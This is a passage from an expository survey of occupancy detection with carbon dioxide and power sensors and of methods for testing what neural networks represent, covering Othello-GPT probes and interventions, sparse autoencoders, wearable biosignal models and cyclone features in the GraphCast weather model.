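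*Using Statistical Models to Detect Occupancy in Buildings* (Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani, Heydarian and Jazizadeh, 2022), a University of Virginia study, compared carbon dioxide sensors near the occupant and in the background in two single-person offices. The occupancy labels came from motion sensors and calendars. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, was 84 and 88 per cent accurate with the nearby sensors and 75 per cent accurate in both offices with the background sensors.

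In one of the offices, the background sensor's 75 per cent may reflect no real information. The same classifier scored exactly 76 per cent there from light alone, from temperature alone and from humidity alone. Identical scores from such different inputs would be expected if the classifier gave the more common answer every time. In the other office, temperature and humidity each gave 63 per cent, so the background sensor's 75 per cent probably reflects some real information.

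Gas readings take longer to reflect the number of people in a large room. Arief-Ang and colleagues compared the cinema's headcounts with gas readings taken up to an hour later, and the match was closest at 32 minutes. They needed no delay for the small office. Even there, brief absences are hard to detect because the gas level has little time to fall before the person returns. The Riga researchers relabelled absences of less than five minutes as occupied, but their model still missed many of the remaining short absences.

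### Moving to another room

Arief-Ang and colleagues retrained their model for each location because the same concentration can mean different numbers of people in different rooms. When the Riga researchers moved a model from their main test room to an almost identical room next door, its F1 score fell by 4.9 per cent. In a much smaller office it fell by 26.7 per cent, or 21.3 per cent with the audio measures. Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues found that models moved between single-person offices lost at most 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with models trained in the same room, and up to 10 points when moved to a conference room.

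Vanhaeverbeke and colleagues found a way to reduce the loss. They expressed each reading relative to the previous 30 days in the same room:

$$z_t = \frac{C_t - \mu_{30}}{\sigma_{30}}$$

Here $C_t$ is the current concentration, $\mu_{30}$ is the average over those days and $\sigma_{30}$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings varied. The usual alternative is to calculate the average and standard deviation once, in the training room, and apply them everywhere. The table gives some balanced accuracies for both procedures.

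| Trained in | Tested in | Scaling from the training room | Scaling from the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large office 1 | Large office 2 | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Large office 1 | Living room | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| Living room | Large office 1 | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| Living room | Large office 2 | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| Living room | Small office | 50.0% | 64.5% |

The room equation helps explain the improvement. Readings determine the number of people only up to a scale factor that depends on the room, and dividing by the room's standard deviation removes much of that factor. The scaled readings are good enough for detecting whether anyone is present, but not for counting people.

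Vanhaeverbeke and colleagues then used the model from the first large office to reconstruct how people occupied the second one. They averaged the model's predictions for each time of day over four months. The profile for working days shows people present before and after noon, with a dip at lunchtime, although the model had never received a label from the second office.

They call this transfer "fully unsupervised", by which they mean that the new room needs no labels. The training room still needed labels, which came from a camera system. They also describe an earlier method that adapted the room equation to new rooms without further labels, but its developers tried it only in simulation.

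Every carbon dioxide result reported here depends on occupancy labels at some stage. These models are in effect probes applied directly to the sensor readings, so they can't show whether a network trained only to forecast carbon dioxide would keep the same information about occupancy, or in what form.

### Presence from office electricity

Jin, Jia and colleagues (2014) came closer to learning without labels in *PresenceSense*, though with electricity meters instead of air sensors. At the University of California, Berkeley, they measured the power use of each graduate student's cubicle once a second and tried to work out from this when the student was there.

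High power use alone isn't a reliable sign of presence, because some people leave a desktop computer running when they go home. Jin and colleagues therefore also used jumps in power, which often accompany arrivals and departures, and the small, rapid fluctuations that occur while somebody is using a device. Together these gave four measurements for each period.

Their algorithm starts with a crude guess. It labels everybody as present from nine in the morning until eight in the evening and absent for the rest of the day. It then repeats the following steps:

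1. For each of the four measurements, it fits a separate classifier to the current labels.
2. The classifiers vote on a new label for every period.
3. Periods whose old and new labels agree stay in the training set, along with a random selection of those whose labels disagree.

Suppose a student regularly goes out from one until two. The schedule labels that hour "present", but the power readings resemble those from the middle of the night, when the label is "absent". If most of the schedule is right, the classifiers learn what absence normally looks like, and their vote overrides the wrong label.

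To show why bad labels can be good enough, Jin and colleagues use a result from learning theory. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the number of examples $m$ that guarantees a good classifier is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept, $N$ is the number of candidate classifiers and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, $(1-2\eta)^2$ is 0.16, so the guarantee needs about six times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. At 50 per cent, no number of examples is enough.

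The formula also suggests a stopping rule for the algorithm, which is to continue as long as the number of labelled examples multiplied by $(1-2\eta)^2$ keeps growing. If a round changes the training set from 10,000 examples with 30 per cent errors to 9,000 with 20 per cent errors, the product rises from 1,600 to 3,240, so the round was worthwhile despite the smaller training set. Estimating the error rate $\eta$ without true labels requires further assumptions, such as how much of the time people are present. The theory also treats errors as random, whereas labels taken from a schedule are wrong in the same way every lunchtime.

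For about two weeks, four of the students recorded when they were present, and Jin and colleagues used these records only to check the results. The algorithm was right between 87 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the student. It recognised 92 to 97 per cent of absences but only 68 to 84 per cent of the time people were present. The best competing method, a simple power threshold tuned on the students' own records, scored between 86 and 90 per cent overall.

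The algorithm's performance depended on its stopping rule. For one student without a desktop computer, it performed best after two rounds, then got much worse as it added wrong labels to its training set.

PresenceSense still had help that a plain forecaster would lack. The starting schedule determined which of the two classes counted as "present". Without a schedule, the model might have separated busy equipment from idle equipment, but nothing would have linked either class to a person. Its results could be matched to individuals because each meter served one person's cubicle. Jin and colleagues had also chosen the four measurements with presence in mind. Even so, the experiment shows that presence can leave such a strong pattern in a signal that a rough and partly wrong timetable is enough to find it.

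### Traffic in outdoor air

Outdoors, nitrogen dioxide mostly reflects vehicles, and the wind mixes exhaust from many streets. In *Tackling air quality with SAPIENS*, Bona, Heatley and colleagues (2026) used traffic to predict pollution in Mexico City, the reverse of what the occupancy studies did. Their data contain no counts of people or vehicles.

Bona and colleagues measured traffic using Google Maps images collected every hour from December 2020 to April 2021. The maps colour roads green where there are no delays, and orange, red and dark red as congestion gets worse. The researchers drew 15 rings around each pollution sensor, out to 1.18 kilometres, and measured how much of each ring was in each colour, which gave 60 numbers an hour for each sensor. A linear method called partial least squares regression compressed these numbers into a few combinations and used them to predict nine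 pollutants.

The main version of the model was trained on data from three monitoring stations and tested on data from a fourth. Its predictions for ozone and carbon monoxide were unbiased. It overestimated nitrogen oxides by less than one standard deviation, and its errors for particles and sulphur dioxide were larger.

The correlations behind these predictions are surprising. At the three training stations, nitrogen dioxide was lower when there was more orange, red and dark red traffic. The time of day is the likely cause. Congestion around the sensors peaked near the middle of the day, while nitrogen dioxide was highest in the morning and fell towards noon, when strong sunlight drives the reactions that turn nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into ozone. Bona and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the link between congestion and ozone comes from traffic and how much from temperature,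 which follows the same daily cycle.

A model given only pollution readings could therefore forecast well from the daily cycle without tracking the number of vehicles on any particular day, much as the office forecaster could forecast well from a timetable.

Comparing the same hours on weekdays and at weekends avoids part of the problem, because sunshine doesn't depend on the day of the week. In many cities nitrogen dioxide is lower at weekends, when there is less traffic. Ozone often stays the same or rises, because there is less nitric oxide from vehicle exhaust to destroy it. Bona and colleagues removed weekends and main holidays from their data to get a more regular traffic pattern, so their results can't show this contrast.

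The lockdowns of spring 2020 came closer to an intervention, because traffic dropped abruptly for reasons unrelated to the weather. Nitrogen dioxide fell in many cities, but a windy month can produce a similar fall, so comparing with the month before is not enough. Researchers trained models on earlier data to predict nitrogen dioxide from the weather and the time of year, then gave them the weather of the lockdown weeks and compared the predictions with the sensor measurements. After this correction, many cities still showed a clear fall, though its size often changed.

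This is good evidence that nitrogen dioxide responds to traffic, but it also shows that the gas is only loosely related to how many people are in a city. Most residents were still at home, so a model that used nitrogen dioxide to measure population would have shown the city emptying out.

No published experiment appears to have trained a network only on air-quality readings, indoors or outdoors, and then checked whether its internal representations contain information about people. An indoor test could use the readings and occupancy records that Vanhaeverbeke and colleagues have made available from the three offices they studied. Researchers could train a forecaster on the carbon dioxide readings alone and keep the occupancy records for the probe.

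## How to test what a network represents

Suppose somebody trains the office forecaster on carbon dioxide readings alone and sets the occupancy records aside. They can then easily fit a probe to predict occupancy from the forecaster's hidden activity, but the probe's score is hard to interpret. Much of the argument over how to interpret such scores has centred on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, where a short program can calculate the exact board position, which the network is never shown.

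### A network that predicts Othello moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares other than the one played, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colours now on the board.

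Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each square began as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing marked C4 as a neighbour of B4.

On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. When they tested that copy on games that did open at C5, its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

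The moves fully determine the state of the board, so a program can work it out from them. The open questions are whether the state of the board can be decoded from the network's activity, and whether the network uses that information.

### Reading the board with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activity $h$ of one layer, here 512 numbers, and computes three weighted sums for each square, one each for black, white and empty. It predicts the state with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between the activity and the prediction. Li and colleagues trained both kinds on the true boards and tested them on held-out examples. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers for each kind of probe.

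| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Even on the untrained network, the nonlinear probe is right about 74 per cent of the time, because many squares are empty and random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. The evidence for learning is therefore the drop in the probe's error rate from 25.4 per cent before training to 1.7 per cent after it. Someone who saw only the probe's 98.3 per cent accuracy on the trained network would overestimate what training contributed.

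### Why a good score can mislead

A probe is also a trained model, and a powerful one may itself compute the property that its users think the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the nonlinear Othello probes, which might have computed the board themselves from network activity that only preserved the moves.

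The quantity may also be easy to read from the raw inputs. In the noise-free office, for example, a linear probe on two readings could recover the exact headcount without any network. If a network only copied its inputs into its hidden layer, a probe on that layer would also score perfectly. Li and colleagues avoided a similar problem. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so they trained their probes to predict the colours of the pieces as well.

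One check is to train the same probe on the raw inputs and see how much better it does on the network's activity. Another is to train it on the activity of a network with the same design but random weights. The two baselines can differ because random layers mix the inputs in many ways, and some mixtures may make a quantity easier for the probe to read than it was in the raw inputs.

Hewitt and Liang's own remedy is the control task. Suppose the real task is to name the part of speech of each word. The control assigns every distinct word a part of speech at random, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help with this, and the probe has to memorise the answers. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

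$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. But selectivity can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74 per cent of the random answers right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself contributed less to the answers than its rivals did. The network's activity can help even in the control task, because if it identifies each word, the probe can use it to memorise that word's random answer.

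For a number such as a headcount, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) provides a suitable version. It shuffles the true values among the examples, trains a control probe on the result, and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on the shuffled values}}$$

If the office probe is typically wrong by 0.4 people and the control by one person, the score is 0.6.

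Hidden activity that tracks the time of day can predict real headcounts fairly well but not shuffled ones, so an ordinary shuffle can't show whether a probe is detecting people or only the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether inserting a stored piece of a model's activity will turn a wrong answer into a right one, and pieces from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones. To control for position, the experimenters shuffled the outcomes only among pieces from the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis still did better than these controls.

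In the office example, the equivalent control swaps headcounts from Tuesdays at eleven only with those from other Tuesdays at eleven. The control probe can still learn that Tuesday mornings are busy, so any advantage the real probe has comes from information about the particular day.

The choice of test data matters for the same reason. If researchers divide the readings at random, the 11.00 reading may go into the probe's training set and the 11.10 reading, taken with the same people in the room, into its test set. All the readings from one day, and preferably from one week, should go into the same set.

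### Changing the activity

A probe that beats all these baselines shows that the information is decodable. Researchers have to change that information to find out whether the network uses it.

Li and colleagues picked a square, say a white disc on E6, and altered the network's activity until the nonlinear probe reported a black disc there. They did this in small steps:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

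$L$ is the probe's loss measured against the altered board, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The method resembles training, except that it changes the activity instead of the weights. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use unaltered activity from earlier moves, so the experimenters started at the fourth layer and repeated the edit in each layer after it.

They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. On a separate set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on these impossible boards are particularly good evidence, because the network can't have learned the legal moves there from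 examples.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was easier to read from the network than Li and colleagues had thought. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". Accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent when probes classified discs in the same network as black or white. Guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game gives 61.8 per cent.

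The recoding works because the players alternate. When black is about to move, "mine" means black, and one move later it means white. A disc's colour therefore depends both on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is. Reversing either one reverses the colour, and no weighted sum of the two does that. The early linear probes failed because researchers trained them to predict whether a disc was black or white, while the network represented whether it was "mine".

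With the right terms, Nanda and colleagues could intervene by addition alone. When they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activity in every layer, the network predicted moves as though the disc had changed sides, averaging 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. These results largely resolve the concern that the probe had computed the board itself, because the probe is only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out which discs have changed colour over a whole game.

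They also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often represented the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Altering the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the network had more than one way of reaching them.

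*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that such experiments support the claim that a network has learned a representation of the board and uses it to make predictions. The experiments don't show that the network could work out the rules of another game from examples, as a general claim of "understanding" might imply.

### Features that nobody named in advance

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a large set of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

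$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big\| h - \sum_i f_i\,d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The strengths $f_i$ can't be negative, and the second term of the loss pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Training needs no labels, but researchers must work out what each direction stands for by looking at when it is active. In the office, they would still need an occupancy log to recognise a direction that represents people. With thousands of directions to search, a few would match the log by chance, so they would need to check any match on new days.

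A sparse autoencoder may also suit some quantities better than others. "The disc on E6 is mine" is either true or false, but the number of people in a room varies throughout the day, and an autoencoder could split it among several directions, such as one for a nearly empty room and another for a full one.

Researchers can check the method on Othello-GPT because they know what the directions ought to include. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features (cited in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*). Later designs have done better, but the results still depend on the design.

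Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. With the original activity, a randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68 per cent of the time, against 50 by chance. When they repeated the measurement with eight kinds of autoencoder, some did better, and the best reached about 75 per cent. A linear probe trained on examples of illegal moves separated them from legal ones accurately, so the network's activity did contain the information needed to tell them apart.

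The gap between linear probes and sparse autoencoders is larger when they are used for interventions. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a chess network's internal representation of the board and measured success by the probability the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is the better starting point for a quantity that researchers can already name and label, such as a headcount.

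### One board or many local rules

Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT has a model of the board in any strong sense. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network computes the board using many small rules tied to particular squares. One rule amounts to "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct the mistake.

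Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about 75 per cent of these, they found single units in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Other units responded mostly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

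A reader of the post replied that a fast parallel computation would look like this anyway. A normal program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, an observer might see no algorithm in them. Another reader pointed out that a transformer can't use the boards it worked out for earlier moves to compute the current one, because they become available only in later layers. Partial, error-prone rules may therefore be close to the best it can do.

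Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the local rules more systematically. Short decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions about the board, explained 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 well. The researchers then switched off the units for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the centre, that move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76 per cent of cases. The units do what the rules describe, but the network usually had another way to predict the move.

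Other researchers have looked for structure that a bag of rules wouldn't require. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt the separate probe directions for each square and colour from a shared set of square codes and colour codes, plus a rule for combining them. The geometry of these codes matches the layout of the board. So the directions that earlier studies found one by one appear to belong to a single scheme.

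The basic finding also holds in other networks. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a blog post, reports linear probes that recover the board state in a smaller, 6-by-6 game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on standard Othello together with a variant. In one of the variants, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe trained on one game changed the predictions for the other almost as well as directions from that other game's own probe. However, they intervened on all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary.

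The strongest evidence against a complete board model comes from testing the network's behaviour. If a network represents the board, it should make the same predictions after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that the Othello network trained on random games did well on this test, while the one trained on championship games usually failed it.

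The same study trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the current intersection for 91 to 99 per cent of examples. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the networks often accepted different continuations. They scored between 0.05 and 0.50 for treating such routes alike, where 1 is perfect. One network gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent when the experimenters replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random valid ones.

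In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample, and had it label other games. A transformer already trained on Othello gave the same label to two games with the same board about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than an untrained one. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the predicted boards often contained errors but still implied the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the next move.

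These results are compatible because many local rules can add up to a board that probes can read and that affects the predictions, but that may still be incomplete or of little help in a new task. In *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, Mitchell (2025) suggests asking what questions someone should be able to answer using a model of the world, which is more precise than asking whether a network has one. For the office forecaster, a reasonable question is what happens to the air when one more person walks in.

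### A test for the air-quality forecaster

Researchers should train the forecaster without giving it the time or date, and have it predict carbon dioxide both ten minutes and an hour ahead. They should also vary the fan speed from day to day, because with constant ventilation the network's activity can't give a better headcount than the raw readings. When the fan speed varies, the network has to estimate the ventilation from earlier readings and use that estimate to interpret later ones, which no single weighted sum of the readings can do.

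They also need an occupancy log that isn't used to train the forecaster or to choose between versions of it. A people counter is better than a diary, because the occupants in Riga who had to keep a diary left the room less often.

The researchers freeze the forecaster's weights, train a linear probe to predict the headcount, and test it on later weeks. As baselines, they train the same probe on the raw readings, on an untrained copy of the network, and on headcounts shuffled across weeks within each hour of the week. Another baseline uses only the current reading and the network's two forecasts.

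If the probe does no better on the network's activations than on the raw readings, the data contain the headcount, but the network may only be passing the readings along. If it beats the raw readings but not the shuffled control, it has probably found the timetable, which a network can infer from the daily rise and fall of the gas even without a clock. If it only matches the last baseline, it may have found the forecast. If it beats all of them, the headcount is decodable and the network has done part of the extraction. A failed probe shows little, as with the black and white probes for Othello, and the researchers might try expressing the headcount in other terms, such as litres of carbon dioxide an hour.

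The next step is to add people inside the network. If $w$ is the list of weights the probe gives to the hidden activity, then

$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

raises the probe's answer by exactly one person. The room equation gives the expected effect on each forecast. The table uses the small office from the earlier worked example and assumes that nobody else arrives or leaves.

| Change | Forecast for ten minutes ahead | Forecast for an hour ahead |
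|---|---|---|
| One more person | +55 ppm | +228 ppm |
| Present concentration 65 ppm higher | +55 ppm | +24 ppm |
| One more person, with twice the airflow | +51 ppm | +156 ppm |

The first two rows show why the network needs two forecasts, because only the longer one distinguishes an extra person from an extra 65 ppm. People come and go in a real office, so a good forecaster's response an hour ahead should be somewhat below 228 ppm. The researchers can estimate the expected response from the log. They should also try random changes of the same size, which should not produce this pattern.

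If both forecasts rise by about the expected amounts, the network uses the headcount. If the forecast rises at first and the effect then fades, the probe has found the concentration. If neither forecast changes, the headcount is decodable, but the experiment hasn't shown that the network uses it. The network may be using another copy of the information, or later layers may respond to a different direction from the one that best predicts the headcount.

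Finally, the researchers repeat the test in a second room with twice the airflow, a rate outside the range in the forecaster's training data. They use the direction from the first room, as Chawla and colleagues did with their two games. Rises near 51 and 156 ppm would mean the network combines the headcount with a separate estimate of the ventilation. Rises near 55 and 228 ppm would mean it has learned a rule for the first room only. The two rooms are the same size because a different size could make the probe's headcounts wrong by a constant factor even if the network worked perfectly.

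Passing in both rooms would show that the forecaster uses a quantity that behaves like the number of people. The network might still lack the concept of a person, since a gas stove could raise the same quantity.

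## Unlabelled things found inside trained networks

The closest evidence comes from networks that researchers trained on pulse recordings, weather maps, photographs, text, proteins or planetary orbits, and then searched for things the training never named. Most of these studies show that such things can be decoded from the network. In fewer studies, researchers changed them inside the network to test whether the output depends on them.

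### Wearable sensors and other time series

Malhotra, TV and colleagues (2017), in *TimeNet*, trained a recurrent network to compress a series of readings into 180 numbers, from which a second network had to rebuild the series. They trained it on 18 public datasets without using the class labels. They then froze the network and fitted classifiers to its 180 numbers on 30 other datasets. On 25 of the 30, these classifiers did at least as well as a standard method that compares two series after stretching them in time. On readings from electrical devices, for example, their error rate was 26.7 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent for the standard method. They did worse than the standard method on one set of cricket umpires' hand signals, with an error rate of 30.8 per cent against 18.0.

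A network can keep the distinctions between classes without receiving the class labels. It is less clear how much of this came from training, because the comparison was with other classification methods, not with an untrained copy of the network. The classifiers were also nonlinear, so they may have computed some of those distinctions themselves.

In *Sense and Learn*, Saeed, Ungureanu and Gfeller (2020) designed eight training tasks in which sensor recordings supply their own targets. In one, the network has to identify how they distorted a signal. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise physical activities, stages of sleep or stress. They describe the results as highly competitive with networks trained on labels from the start. One of their applications used WiFi signals, which change as people move about a room. These changes are a side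 effect of people's presence, as are changes in carbon dioxide levels.

*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) reports that age and sex can be read out from two networks, one trained on pulse signals, which a watch measures by shining light into the skin, and the other on electrocardiograms. Age estimates were off by a little over three years on average for the pulse network and by more than six for the electrocardiogram network. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, the readouts distinguished them correctly about 99 per cent of the time from the pulse network and 95 per cent from the electrocardiogram network.

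*BCG-FM* (2026) uses the same approach on ballistocardiograms, which record the slight body movements caused by each heartbeat. For users aged 18 to 70, the readout predicted age with an average error of 3.26 years and explained 78 per cent of its variation. The readout was a transformer, so it may have extracted some of the information that was less accessible in the frozen network's output.

Neither study used age or sex as a training target, but the training did involve information about people. The networks learned by comparison. Each example was a pair of recordings from the same person, in BCG-FM's case from nights up to 90 days apart. Write $h_i$ for the network's summary of one recording, $h_i^+$ for its summary of the other, $s$ for a measure of similarity and $\tau$ for a constant. The usual loss for such pairs is

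$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

where $j$ runs over everybody in the current batch. The loss is small when the summary makes it easy to pick out the same person's other recording from everyone else's. If the network finds all the candidates equally similar, the loss for a batch of 100 people is the logarithm of 100, or 4.6.

Age and sex barely change in 90 days, and they differ between people, so representing them lowers this loss. The same is true of anything else that stays with a user. If each person keeps the same device in the same place, recognising the device also lowers the loss. Whoever built the pairs had to know which person each recording came from, and that knowledge works like a label for identity. An office forecaster is trained without that information, so these results are only indirect evidence that it would come to track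 people.

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) maps the internal activity of a self-supervised model trained on wearable data in two dimensions, and reports clear patterns by age, gender and body mass index. Such a map can suggest what to probe for, but it doesn't measure how accurately a probe could predict a person's age from that activity.

*From Packets to Patterns* (2026) looks for habits in encrypted internet traffic without specifying them in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split a transformer's 64-number summaries into 512 candidate features, which somebody still has to interpret.

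Researchers have also intervened on time-series foundation models, which train on many unrelated series so that one network can forecast or complete new ones. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) looked for internal directions that distinguish series with a trend or a regular cycle from series without one. Adding such a direction to a model's activity put a trend or a cycle into its output, which is evidence that the models use these directions. But a trend is visible in the series itself, so a model can detect it without inferring a hidden cause.

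### Storms and sea ice in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Its training targets come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model. GraphCast holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe and updates them in 16 layers.

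MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of GraphCast's eighth layer and examined when and where the resulting features were active. One feature tracked the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, and another tracked the ice around Antarctica. Sea ice affects the air above it but appears in neither GraphCast's input nor its output, so it is a latent variable, like the number of people in the office.

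MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the evidence is only a correlation. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, and GraphCast has other ways to follow the seasons. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) lists information about the time and solar heating among its inputs. A feature that tracked only the season would rise and fall with the ice in an ordinary year. Checking the feature in years with unusually little ice would show whether it follows the ice itself.

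MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The features it found had daily and yearly rhythms too, so a rhythm alone is not evidence of learning. The trained model's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random copy's features mostly responded to particular regions of the globe.

Beylich and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of GraphCast and two other models back into weather maps. They found that the models form the large-scale pattern first and add finer detail in later layers. The maps show temperature, wind and other quantities that the models are trained to output, so they are not evidence that the models represent anything their training labels don't name.

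Tropical cyclones are unlabelled in a weaker sense than sea ice. They are visible in the pressure and wind fields GraphCast receives, but nothing in those fields marks them as cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette used an outside dataset of cyclone locations to test each autoencoder feature separately. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48 at predicting whether a point lay inside a cyclone, even though points outside cyclones were about 10,000 times as common as points inside. The best of the 512 individual units scored 0.01. A probe that read all 512 units together would have been a stronger baseline.

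They then changed the cyclone feature while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. If $f$ is the strength of the feature at some point on the globe and $d$ is its direction, their intervention amounts to

$$h' = h + \gamma f d$$

with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5. They repeated it at every six-hour step for ten days. Positive values gave a stronger hurricane and negative values a weaker one. Except at the largest value, where the storm grew out of control, it kept roughly to its path and died away over land. For moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that physics requires. MacMillan and Ouellette aren't sure whether that reflects what the feature represents or the ability of later layers to repair an odd input.

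The change is proportional to $f$, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore shows that GraphCast uses the feature to set the strength of an existing storm, but it doesn't test whether switching the feature on over calm water would produce a new one.

#### How many cyclone features there are

Calling one feature "the cyclone feature" also oversimplifies the result, which varied between autoencoders. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer, identical except for their random starting points. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, after the end of GraphCast's training data. The best feature's median F1 score for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the autoencoders. Its lead over the second-best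 feature was 0.308 in one autoencoder but only 0.027 in another.

They also estimated how many features share the information about each property of a cyclone. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total match with some property, the effective number of features is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

which equals 10 when ten features share the match equally. In their main autoencoder, this number was about 19 for position, 60 for the shape of the pressure field and 703 for intensity, out of 4,096 features. Individual features changed from one autoencoder to the next, but the general arrangement recurred.

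The match also varied over a storm's life. Early in Hurricane Dorian (2019), the leading feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. Once the hurricane was fully developed, the F1 score reached 0.846. In GraphCast's later layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's present position matched its position six hours ahead even better. This is natural in a network that turns the present state into a forecast, but it means that a probe's score may depend on which moment the researcher trains it to predict.

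#### Features that matter without meaning anything

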